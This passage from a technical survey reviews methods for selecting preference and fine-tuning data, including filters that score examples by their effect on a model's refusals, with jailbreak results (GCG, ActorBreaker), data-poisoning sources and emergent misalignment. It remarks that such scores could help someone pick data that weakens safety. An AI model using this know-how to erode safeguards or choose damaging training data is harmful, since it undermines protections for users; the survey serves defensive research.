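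Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and measured how often these models scored the better of two responses higher. Training on all the data gave the highest overall accuracy for three of the four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the selected tenth, 63% with a random tenth and 84% with the full dataset. On safety questions, training on the selected tenth gave higher accuracy than training on all the data for all four datasets, by 1.4 to 4.3 points.

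### Keeping the middle

Zhang and colleagues started from influence functions. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained two models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, for five epochs. After each epoch they estimated each training pair's influence on the validation loss as the dot product of gradients, leaving out the Hessian. They sorted the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately.

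Training on the low-influence third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew. With the high-influence third, the loss fell at first and then rose, even though the margin kept growing.

The average loss normally rises when the average margin shrinks, but both can rise together. Suppose one test pair's margin grows from 3 to 6 and another's falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The average margin rises by 1, but the average loss rises too, because the first pair's loss was already close to zero and falls by only 0.05, while the second pair's rises by 0.50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was overfitting to a narrow set of pairs at the expense of the rest.

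They blame the validation labels, which are subjective judgements and so only approximate what people prefer. In their derivation, errors in these labels weaken the correlation between estimated and true influence, which makes the top of the ranking less reliable. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a pair with a higher estimate still has a higher expected true influence. The case for discarding the top pairs therefore depends on the overfitting in the experiment.

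#### A cheaper substitute

Calculating the influence of 5,000 pairs on the 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours. Zhang and colleagues replaced this calculation with two scores that need only forward passes and together take five minutes. LossDiff is the current model's DPO loss on a pair minus the loss of a model trained on the validation pairs, so it has the same form as RHO-LOSS. Its correlation with influence was 0.77 on the smaller model. The other score, the implicit reward margin, had a correlation with influence of 0.67 on the larger model early on, but this fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch.

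The combined method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both scores. On the larger models, filtering on either score alone keeps 80% of the pairs, apparently by cutting the top and bottom tenths, and 64% pass both filters. The next table gives win rates on UltraFeedback prompts against the same model before DPO. The reward-model filter keeps the pairs with the largest difference in quality according to an outside reward model.

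| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 61.4 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 65.9 | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 75.3 | 81.5 | 86.1 |

The gain over training on everything averaged 8.8 points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen3 across four sets of prompts. Most of the gain seems to come from LossDiff. On the UltraFeedback prompts, Llama reached 82.4 with LossDiff alone and 76.9 with the margin alone, and the latter was slightly below training on everything.

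These results don't show that discarding the top-scoring pairs helps. Zhang and colleagues always cut equal shares from both ends, so the whole benefit could come from removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Llama's win rate was 64.3 when they trained it only on the discarded pairs, but that set is smaller and mixes both ends. The separate evidence against the top-scoring pairs comes from the probe, where small models trained repeatedly on about 1,700 pairs, which makes overfitting more likely than in a normal run.

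### How the scores are related

Selective DPO and reward-gap selection would rank pairs in opposite orders if they used the same scoring model. A pair's DPO loss falls as its reward gap grows, so the pair with the smallest gap has the highest loss.

Selective DPO and LossDiff are more similar than they appear. Held-out loss is the irreducible-loss term of RHO-LOSS. That term did badly on its own with images because it doesn't account for what the model already knows. But before DPO starts, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same loss, about 0.69, and RHO-LOSS is 0.69 minus the held-out loss. Choosing the pairs with the lowest held-out loss is therefore the same as choosing those with the highest RHO-LOSS, calculated once before training.

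Zhang and colleagues calculate LossDiff after an epoch of training, when the current losses differ. The table applies the scores to three invented pairs. For simplicity, every held-out loss comes from one model trained on other pairs. Its margins on the three invented pairs are 3.0, 2.0 and −2.2. The reward gaps come from the current model after one epoch.

| Preference pair | Reward gap | Held-out loss | Loss difference before training | Loss difference after one epoch |
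|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: a bomb-making request, with the refusal preferred | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Useful: the frozen program question, with the instructions preferred | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Mislabelled: the router question, with a refusal preferred by mistake | −2.0 | 2.31 | −1.61 | −0.18 |

A developer who could keep only one pair would choose the familiar refusal under Selective DPO and the mislabelled router question under reward-gap selection. After one epoch, the familiar refusal again has the middle loss difference. Only RHO-LOSS, which takes the highest difference, would pick the frozen program question at that stage. A developer who kept the larger shares of pairs that Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use would probably keep the frozen program question too.

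The example explains much of the apparent conflict between "easy" and "middle". The refusal's loss difference is the highest before training and drops to zero once the model has learned the refusal, which puts it in the middle of the ranking. Influence behaves the same way, and Zhang and colleagues note that well-learned pairs fall in its middle range. Both methods therefore tend to keep easy pairs and remove mislabelled ones.

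RHO-LOSS may also avoid the overfitting seen with high-influence pairs, because it rescores pairs throughout training. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the top third once and kept training on it. None of the three studies tested a version of DPO that rescores pairs at every step.

Reward-gap selection remains the exception. Qi and colleagues compared it with Selective DPO, whose win rates of 16.6 to 18.1 were no better than those of random selection on any of the four datasets. However, they kept only a tenth of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had already found that very small shares work poorly because they contain only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how its inventors define it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about keeping the easiest half of the pairs.

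### Does label noise explain the rest?

Preference labels are often doubtful. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was better in the fifth, which contains code, where mistakes are easier to spot. A disagreement is not always a labelling error, since the reward model can be wrong and some responses are nearly identical.

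The hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues print look mislabelled. In the easiest pairs, the preferred response is short and clear, while the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing in the voice of an excited child. In the hardest pairs, the preferred response is the rambling one. In one of them, the task is to say whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets. The preferred response starts with "Oh my gosh!" and the rejected response is "Yes." A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid the childish style will get this pair wrong. The pairs of medium difficulty have correct labels and require long additions or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

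Their label-reversal test cannot rule out this kind of noise. If a quarter of the hardest pairs have the wrong label, reversing all of them makes the other three-quarters wrong. They got better evidence by reversing only the labels that a reward model judged wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did, so correcting detectable errors explains little of Selective DPO's gain.

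Removing doubtful pairs may help more than relabelling them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward-model filter achieved about 80% of LossDiff-IRM's improvement for Llama on UltraFeedback prompts, and about half for Qwen3. This filter also removes pairs whose responses are equally good, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of removing label errors alone.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering can remove useful pairs. They combined the five datasets and kept pairs with clear prompts, high-scoring preferred responses and a ranking that matched the reward model's. A Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above the 54.0 it reached with the best single dataset, and its results on code and instruction-following fell. Adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, raised the average to 56.0. The final mixture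 was still 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on all eight models tested.

Noise should be a serious problem for reward-gap selection. If a fifth or more of the gaps were negative, as the reward-model disagreements might suggest, then the scoring model would prefer the rejected response in every pair in the selected tenth. Most of those labels must still be correct, because otherwise the reward models trained on them would have learned to prefer worse responses.

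The extreme end of the ranking may still contain many errors. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps reached 70.6% accuracy, but one trained on the smallest 5% reached only 62.8%. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the smaller set still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that produced a reward model with 73.3% accuracy.

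One method tries to separate unlearned pairs from mislabelled ones by combining the current model's margin with an outside reward model's. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, it reached a win rate of 80.0 with Llama, below LossDiff-IRM's 84.0, and 67.8 with Qwen3, slightly above LossDiff-IRM's 67.3.

### Judges and length

Only part of Selective DPO's gain comes from longer answers. Controlling for length reduces the improvement by about 27% for Mistral and 32% for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours long answers.

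The responses Qi and colleagues selected were about 7% longer than the Skywork average. Choosing the longest tenth of the pairs gave the reward model 73.0% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for random selection and 75.9% for the pairs with the smallest gaps, so length accounts for some of the benefit there too. Dividing each response's reward by its length lowered accuracy to 74.2%.

Zhang and colleagues call their win rates length-controlled, but their only control is an instruction telling the judge to ignore length. Their win rates near 80% also cannot be compared with those near 20% in the other studies, because their opponent is the same model before DPO, which is much weaker than the other studies' opponent, GPT-4 Turbo.

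Judge bias could exaggerate all three results, but it doesn't explain why opposite selection rules both appear to work. More likely reasons are that the studies kept different shares of the pairs and trained different models, and that reward-gap selection's advantage over a random tenth of the pairs is small. No study tested all three rules with the same model, share of pairs and judge.

### Does the model determine which pairs are good?

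Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair's value depends on the model, partly because the pairs selected for different model families overlap so little. These overlaps need to be compared with chance, since if two unrelated selections each contained 64% of all pairs, 64% of the pairs in one would still appear in the other.

The other studies found more agreement between models. Gao and colleagues saw a similar learning order across four models. Qi and colleagues scored the Skywork pairs with Llama, Gemma and Tulu models in turn. The reward models trained on the resulting selections were 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% accurate, all well above the accuracy with random selection.

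These findings are compatible because two models can agree on which pairs are hardest and still benefit from different shares of them, as the Qwen 2.5 models did. LossDiff should also vary more between models than held-out loss does, because subtracting one loss from another removes much of the difficulty that all models share and leaves what a particular model has yet to learn.

Training each model on pairs chosen for the others would directly test whether another model's choices do harm. Gao and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, which helped slightly less than the larger model's own ranking.

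### What pairwise data can teach

All three methods assume that each pair has a right answer that the model should eventually learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from how often the data favour one response over another. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ at

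$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

In DPO, the score is the implicit reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training on this model's loss finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to those in the data. Responses that are compared more often in the data get more weight.

Suppose three in four annotators prefer a direct answer to a medical question and the fourth prefers a more cautious one. The correct margin is log 3, about 1.1. A model that has learned this margin perfectly still has a loss of 0.29 on each majority label and 1.39 on each minority label. Selective DPO would tend to remove the minority labels, and training on the rest would then keep increasing the margin, as if all the annotators agreed. Reward-gap selection would favour the minority labels and could reverse the preference. Selection can therefore change which preferences the model learns, as well as how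 quickly it learns them.

Some preferences also don't fit any set of scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three get the same score, which gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair. These pairs would look moderately hard at any model size, even though their labels are correct.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. Olmo 3's pairs from a large and a small Qwen3 model have roughly this structure, so the score learned from them reflects every difference between the two models, including how readily each gives in to pushback.

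In the theory, preferences are also easier to learn from limited data when the margins between responses are large and when the comparisons connect the responses to one another. The first condition supports keeping clear-cut pairs, though the margins are those in people's preferences, not in a model's current rewards. Connections matter because comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about how A compares with C. A filter that removes most comparisons on a subject breaks these links, however accurate the remaining labels are. This may partly explain why Mistral lost mathematical ability under Selective DPO, and why Djuhera and colleagues had to put mathematics and code pairs back into their mixture.

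## Scores made for safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished chat model for a new task, such as translation or mathematics, can weaken its refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven such tasks. Higher learning rates usually improved results on the task but also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. A developer who looks only at task results could therefore make a model unsafe without noticing.

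One remedy is to add safety examples that teach the model what it is missing, and another is to remove the ordinary examples that make it less safe. Studies of both mostly report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers, so lower is better.

### Finding the safety examples a model still needs

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether it matters which safety examples a developer adds. They gave each model harmful prompts from the Aegis safety dataset and separated the prompts it refused from those it answered. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two groups differed only in their prompts. All three models had a lower attack success rate after training on the prompts they had answered than after training on those they had refused.

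Their method, DataRx, replaces this yes-or-no test with a score. It uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a model computes for each token. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, spread over 20 types of harm.
2. Run them through the model. In each layer $l$, average the final token's hidden state over the refusals to get a refusal centre $C_r^l$, and over the compliant answers to get a compliance centre $C_c^l$.
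3. Give any prompt $x$ and response $y$ a refusal score, which measures how much closer its hidden states $h^l$ are to the refusal centres than to the compliance centres, averaged over the $K$ layers:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\big[\cos(h^l, C_r^l) - \cos(h^l, C_c^l)\big]$$

4. Let the model answer each candidate prompt itself, and rank the candidates by

$$R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

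where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the refusal in the dataset and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's own answer.

DataRx compares two responses inside one model, so it doesn't need the second model that a loss difference uses to score a single response. However, the model must write an answer to every candidate prompt. The table gives invented scores for three candidates.

| Candidate | Score of the dataset's refusal | Score of the model's own answer | DataRx score |
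|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb-making request, which the model already refuses | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| A request for a phishing email, which the model writes | 0.28 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| The router question, with a refusal pasted in by mistake | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |

The score filters out the familiar refusal and selects the request that the model still gets wrong. But it also ranks the mislabelled router question highly, because the formula has no equivalent of the holdout model's loss. Zhang and colleagues avoid such cases by considering only harmful prompts with refusals, so the method depends on first identifying harmful prompts correctly.

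#### Results with 1% safety data

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from Aegis or a second dataset, BeaverTails. The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. "Balanced refusals" are refusals of harmful requests, chosen in equal numbers from each type of harm.

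| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to low-quality examples in the dataset. Balanced refusals are a fairer comparison for DataRx than the random selection cited in the paper's abstract, because DataRx also uses only refusals. On BeaverTails, balanced refusals alone achieve roughly two-thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection. DataRx still did better than balanced refusals in all six comparisons, by a wide margin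 on BeaverTails and by 1 to 3 points on Aegis. Accuracy on the new tasks generally changed by no more than about 2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction helps. They selected 100 examples either by the refusal score of the dataset's response alone or by the full difference. Selecting by the difference led to lower attack success rates for every model and dataset. With Llama 3 and Aegis, for example, the rate was 0.7% instead of 3.4%. This is good evidence that a score for safety data should account for what the model already does.

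Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the longest responses in Aegis left it with an attack success rate of 53.7%, seven times the rate with random examples. A general score that favours long responses could also make a model less safe. Safer models tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't mean that a selection is good.

### Reading the refusal signal in a reasoning model

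Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so developers can look for missing safety behaviour there too. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state how likely the model is to refuse. Its 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from a chat dataset.

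Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the model's thinking. In poorly aligned models, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the thinking and levelled off, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed marker that ends the thinking. They call this drop the refusal cliff and traced it to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Disabling some of these heads reduced attack success to below 10%, which suggests that the models had the signal needed to refuse but suppressed it.

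The selection score is the size of the drop:

$$\text{score}(x) = I - I'$$

where $I$ is the probability on the plateau and $I'$ is the probability at the end. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final value of 0.2 scores 0.7. One that the model refuses throughout, at 0.9 and 0.88, scores 0.02.

Yin and colleagues applied the score to 40,000 safety examples from the WildJailbreak dataset and trained on the 700 with the largest drops. They compared this with training on all 40,000 and with two other filters, one using keywords to find unsafe cases and the other using a language model as a judge. The table gives attack success rates for two distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 7 billion parameters.

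| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full dataset | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Language-model judge | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The paper calls the results comparable. Training on any of the selections prevented most harmful answers, but the models trained on 700 examples still answered two to six times as many harmful requests as those trained on the full dataset. They kept slightly more of their general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8B model's score fell from 42.7% to 41.7% after training on 700 examples and to 40.7% after training on the full dataset.

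The comparison doesn't establish that the score chose the right 700 examples, because it doesn't include a random selection of the same size. It also doesn't show that the other filters need thousands of examples. Those filters give a yes-or-no answer for each example, and the keyword rules selected 21,566 while the judge selected 5,616. A few hundred of those might have worked just as well.

The score also doesn't depend on the response in the dataset, so it can't detect a bad one. And it is low for harmful requests that the model was never likely to refuse. If the probability of refusal starts at 0.15 and ends at 0.10, the score is 0.05, even though the model answers the request. DataRx would rank such a request highly, because its ranking depends on what the model does rather than on a fall in the probability of refusal.

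### Finding ordinary examples that weaken safety

A harmless question with a good answer can have negative value as a training example when performance is measured by how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset used to test DavIR. The attack success rate against the model on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11% to 62%. Filters that look for harmful content miss many of the examples responsible for this increase because their content is harmless.

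Several groups have built filters that score training examples by their likely effect on a model's safety. The same scores could help someone pick damaging data, which is a reason to be careful about publishing them.

#### Bilevel selection

SEAL, which Shen, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns a weight for every training example. It needs the fine-tuning data and a separate dataset of safe examples. The aim is to find weights $w$ such that a model fine-tuned on the weighted data has a low loss on the safe dataset:

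$$\min_w\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,L(z_i;\theta)$$

The problem is called bilevel because one minimisation is nested inside another. Solving it directly would require fine-tuning a model again every time the weights change. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), SEAL instead ranks examples by the difference in loss between a model that balances the task against the safe dataset and one that learns only the task.

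Suppose the balanced model has a loss of 1.9 on an answer and the task-only model has a loss of 1.2. The balanced model can't fit the answer well without doing worse on the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight. An answer with losses of 1.3 and 1.2 conflicts little with the safe data and keeps most of its weight. SEAL is therefore a loss-difference method that uses the safe dataset where RHO-LOSS uses a holdout set.

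The usual threshold removes the worst-ranked fifth of the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, tested SEAL at this threshold on three models and three datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics, with 10,000 examples each. Compared with removing a random fifth, SEAL lowered attack success in five of the nine cases and raised it in four, with almost no change on average. Usefulness stayed within about 1 point of random removal. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the over 100,000 examples in the safe dataset themselves weaken safety. SEAL took 6 hours on eight GPUs to rank Alpaca.

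#### Token-level selection

A filter that discards whole examples also discards whatever was useful in them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, therefore score each token of a response. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes two copies of the original model, one on harmful requests with harmful answers and one on good examples of the new task. The score of a token is

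$$L_{\text{useful}} - L_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each term is the loss of one copy on that token. A token scores highly if the harmful copy predicts it much better than the useful copy does. In an invented example, the opening word "Sure" has a loss of 2.0 under the useful copy and 0.3 under the harmful one, giving 1.7. The name of a keyboard shortcut, with losses of 0.8 and 2.5, scores −1.7. If both copies have learned equally well to predict the dashes in a bulleted list, the two losses cancel.

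TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and excludes a chosen share of the highest-scoring ones from the training loss. The model still trains on the rest of each response. An extended version repeatedly retrains the harmful copy on the examples that best match it, to improve the scores.

Fine-tuning moved the model towards unsafe behaviour most strongly at the first few tokens of a response, which determine whether it answers or refuses. Excluding the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but less useful, because those tokens also carry information about the task. Some later tokens were harmful too, so a score is needed to choose which tokens to exclude. In the paper's experiments, TOSS improved both safety and usefulness over SEAL, but it requires training two extra models.

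#### Representation filters

Layer-aware filtering (LARF) scores an example by its hidden states, much as DataRx does. It needs a set of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and a set of harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse.

The method first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It scales each layer's parameters up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how many of the harmless prompts the model refuses. In Llama 3, layer 13 made the most difference. LARF then averages that layer's hidden states over the compliant answers and over the refusals, and scores each training example by

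$$\cos(h, h_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(h, h_{\text{safe}})$$

This score is DataRx's refusal score with the sign reversed, read from one layer. Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples out of 10,000. Compared with random removal, this lowered attack success in eight of the nine cases and left it unchanged in the other. The average reduction was 2.7 points, and the largest was 6. Results on the new tasks changed by less than 1 point. Ranking Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU.

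LARF does not consider how the model would have answered the training prompt. A compliant answer scores the same whether it would change the model's behaviour or match it exactly. DataShield, by the team that later developed DataRx, takes the difference into account. It uses 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and subtracts the average hidden state of the refusals from that of the compliant answers. The result is a vector $v$, the compliance direction. The method reads it from the layer where it best separates the two kinds of answer. An example's score is

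$$(h_{\text{train}} - h_{\text{own}})\cdot v$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ is the average hidden state over the training response and $h_{\text{own}}$ is the same average for the model's own response. To save time, the method replaces $h_{\text{own}}$ with the hidden state at the end of the prompt. DataRx looks for safety examples that are more like a refusal than the model's own answer is, while DataShield looks for ordinary examples that are more like compliance.

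The reason for measuring compliance comes from an experiment on Llama 3. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model's hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they had moved along the compliance direction, meaning the model had become more likely to answer harmful requests. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models.

Removing the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples reduced the success rate of DirectHarm4 attacks on the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 from 62% to 33%, compared with 40% for LARF. On Dolly, another general instruction dataset, the rate fell from 81% to 47%. Both filtered rates were still at least three times the original model's 11%. Removing a fixed fifth of the examples leaves many damaging ones in place when the damage is widespread.

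These comparisons need some caution because the results for Dolly probably contain copying errors. One rival method has identical figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5's unfiltered figures are identical to another rival's figures for Llama 3. The paper also reports no results on usefulness after filtering, which matters because the filter tends to flag long, open-ended answers that a developer may want to keep.

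#### Harmfulness scores from gradients

GradShield, a method from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, is for companies that fine-tune models on data sent in by customers. Its inputs are the customer's data, the original model and a single harmful prompt. As a simple measure of safety, it takes the model's first token after that prompt and computes

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

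A logit is the number that a model assigns to a token before converting it to a probability. "I" often begins a refusal, and "Sure" often begins a compliant answer. The harmfulness score of a training example $z$ is

$$g\big(\nabla L(z)\big)\cdot\nabla S$$

where $g$ turns the gradient into the step that the optimiser would take, as LESS does. A positive score means that training on $z$ lowers $S$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a score of 20, one step would lower $S$ by about 0.2. The score is a close relative of TracIn, with a measure of refusal in place of the loss on a target example. Hu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, averaging such scores over training approximates the leave-one-out effect on safety. The practical version uses only the original model's gradients.

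The threshold adapts to the data. The company first fine-tunes on all the examples and runs a safety test, and filters nothing if the model passes. If the model fails, the company fits one or two bell curves to the scores and sets a threshold to separate the harmful examples from the rest. It then fine-tunes again from the original model and tests both safety and usefulness. If the model fails either test, the company moves the threshold and tries again.

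Hu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples from one of three harmful sources. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard is a classifier that filters by content.

| Harmful source | No defence | Safety examples added | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 98 | 93 | 7 | 1 |
| Toxic conversations | 16 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
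| Examples with no openly harmful content | 75 | 8 | 53 | 1 |

The quality of the summaries was the same with GradShield as without a defence. On other tasks, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on three datasets and rose by 4 points on GSM8K. SEAL, tested on the first two sources, left the rates at 98% and 15%. Scoring the data took about as long as one epoch of training, and each filtering round adds another fine-tuning run.

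Most of these tests are easier than filtering Alpaca, because the harmful examples come from a different source and their scores form a separate cluster. When half of the data was harmful, one round of filtering left an attack success rate of 26%, and a second round reduced it to 1%. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds.

#### Tracing gradients through a full post-training dataset

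Reddy and colleagues applied gradient scores to a far larger dataset, the 939,343 demonstrations of Tulu 3. They used 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF as targets. They took gradients from only the last four blocks of layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to save computation. They compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters, scored each demonstration by how well its gradient matched the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs.

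Four models fine-tuned on the remaining data were attacked in two ways. GCG adds a string of characters, optimised against the model, to a harmful request. ActorBreaker approaches the request gradually over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model | GCG, all data | GCG, random 20% removed | GCG, filtered | ActorBreaker, all data | ActorBreaker, random 20% removed | ActorBreaker, filtered |
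|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 37.7 |

Filtering helped in every case, though most attacks that worked before it still worked afterwards. It reduced usefulness only slightly. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost at most 1 point.

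The filter's effect depended on the threshold. For Llama 3.2 1B, GCG's success rate fell steadily from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose from 0% to 20%, but it returned to 39.0% when Reddy and colleagues removed 40%, possibly because the filter also removes data that supports safety. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets built for safety training, including some plain refusals of harmful requests. A refusal and a harmful answer can concern the same subject, and the score only measures similarity to harmful answers. Subtracting similarity to safe answers might correct this, but an older gradient method that does so gave less protection than the new filter for all four models.

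### What the reference examples leave out

Every method in this section needs some definition of safe behaviour, and most take it from a small set of examples.

| Method | What counts as safe | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DataRx, LARF, DataShield | Refusals of harmful requests | Compliant answers to harmful requests |
| Refusal-cliff selection | Refusals of harmful requests | Ordinary answers to harmless requests |
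| SEAL | A large dataset assumed to be safe | A model trained only on the task |
| TOSS | Good examples of the new task | Harmful requests with harmful answers |
| GradShield | "I" as the first token after a harmful prompt | "Sure" after the same prompt |
| Gradient tracing | No safe examples | Unsafe responses |

If both sets contain the same kind of request, the difference between them mostly reflects whether the model refuses or complies. The refusal-cliff probe, however, was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmful subjects. A high plateau could then mean that the model has detected a dangerous topic, even if it was not going to refuse.

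None of the small reference sets includes good answers to harmless requests that look harmful. The beekeeper's question has an alarming subject and a helpful answer, so its hidden states could easily be closer to those of the compliant answers than to those of the refusals. A filter that removes many such examples would make the model safer by the usual measure but worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful. Adding good answers to such harmless requests to the safe references might help. Reddy and colleagues checked for over-refusal after their filtering and found little change. Three models refused slightly fewer harmless prompts and one refused slightly more.

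A harm that the references don't cover can still raise an example's score if it involves the same general readiness to comply. GradShield offers some support for this. Hu and colleagues found that one harmful prompt was enough and that the choice of prompt made little difference. But GradShield's safety test has the same limit as its score. Hu and colleagues assume the test is accurate and exclude attacks that hide harmful behaviour behind a secret trigger or a cipher.

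Reddy and colleagues tried a harder case, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on code with security flaws can make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. They compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 matching secure ones, using the fine-tuned models' harmful answers as targets. With gradients from the fine-tuned models, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 87% of the time for Mistral and 60% for Qwen. With gradients from the models before this fine-tuning, the figures were 43% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who ran this filter before training would have had almost no warning, even with those harmful answers as targets.

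Some failures don't involve refusal, such as Olmo 3's tendency to give in to pushback. There is no particular reason to expect a score for compliance with harmful requests to flag the preference pairs that caused this tendency. A developer could instead use sycophantic responses as the targets for gradient tracing, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, but they tested only general safety, with one set of targets.

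## Do the scores predict what retraining does?

In a retraining test, researchers check a score by using it to choose which examples to remove or add, retraining the model and measuring its behaviour. Testing every example separately would take too many training runs, so they test examples in groups. Some train models on random subsets of the data and compare the results with the score's predictions. Others remove the highest-scoring examples at once and see whether the behaviour changes.

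### Predicting results on random subsets

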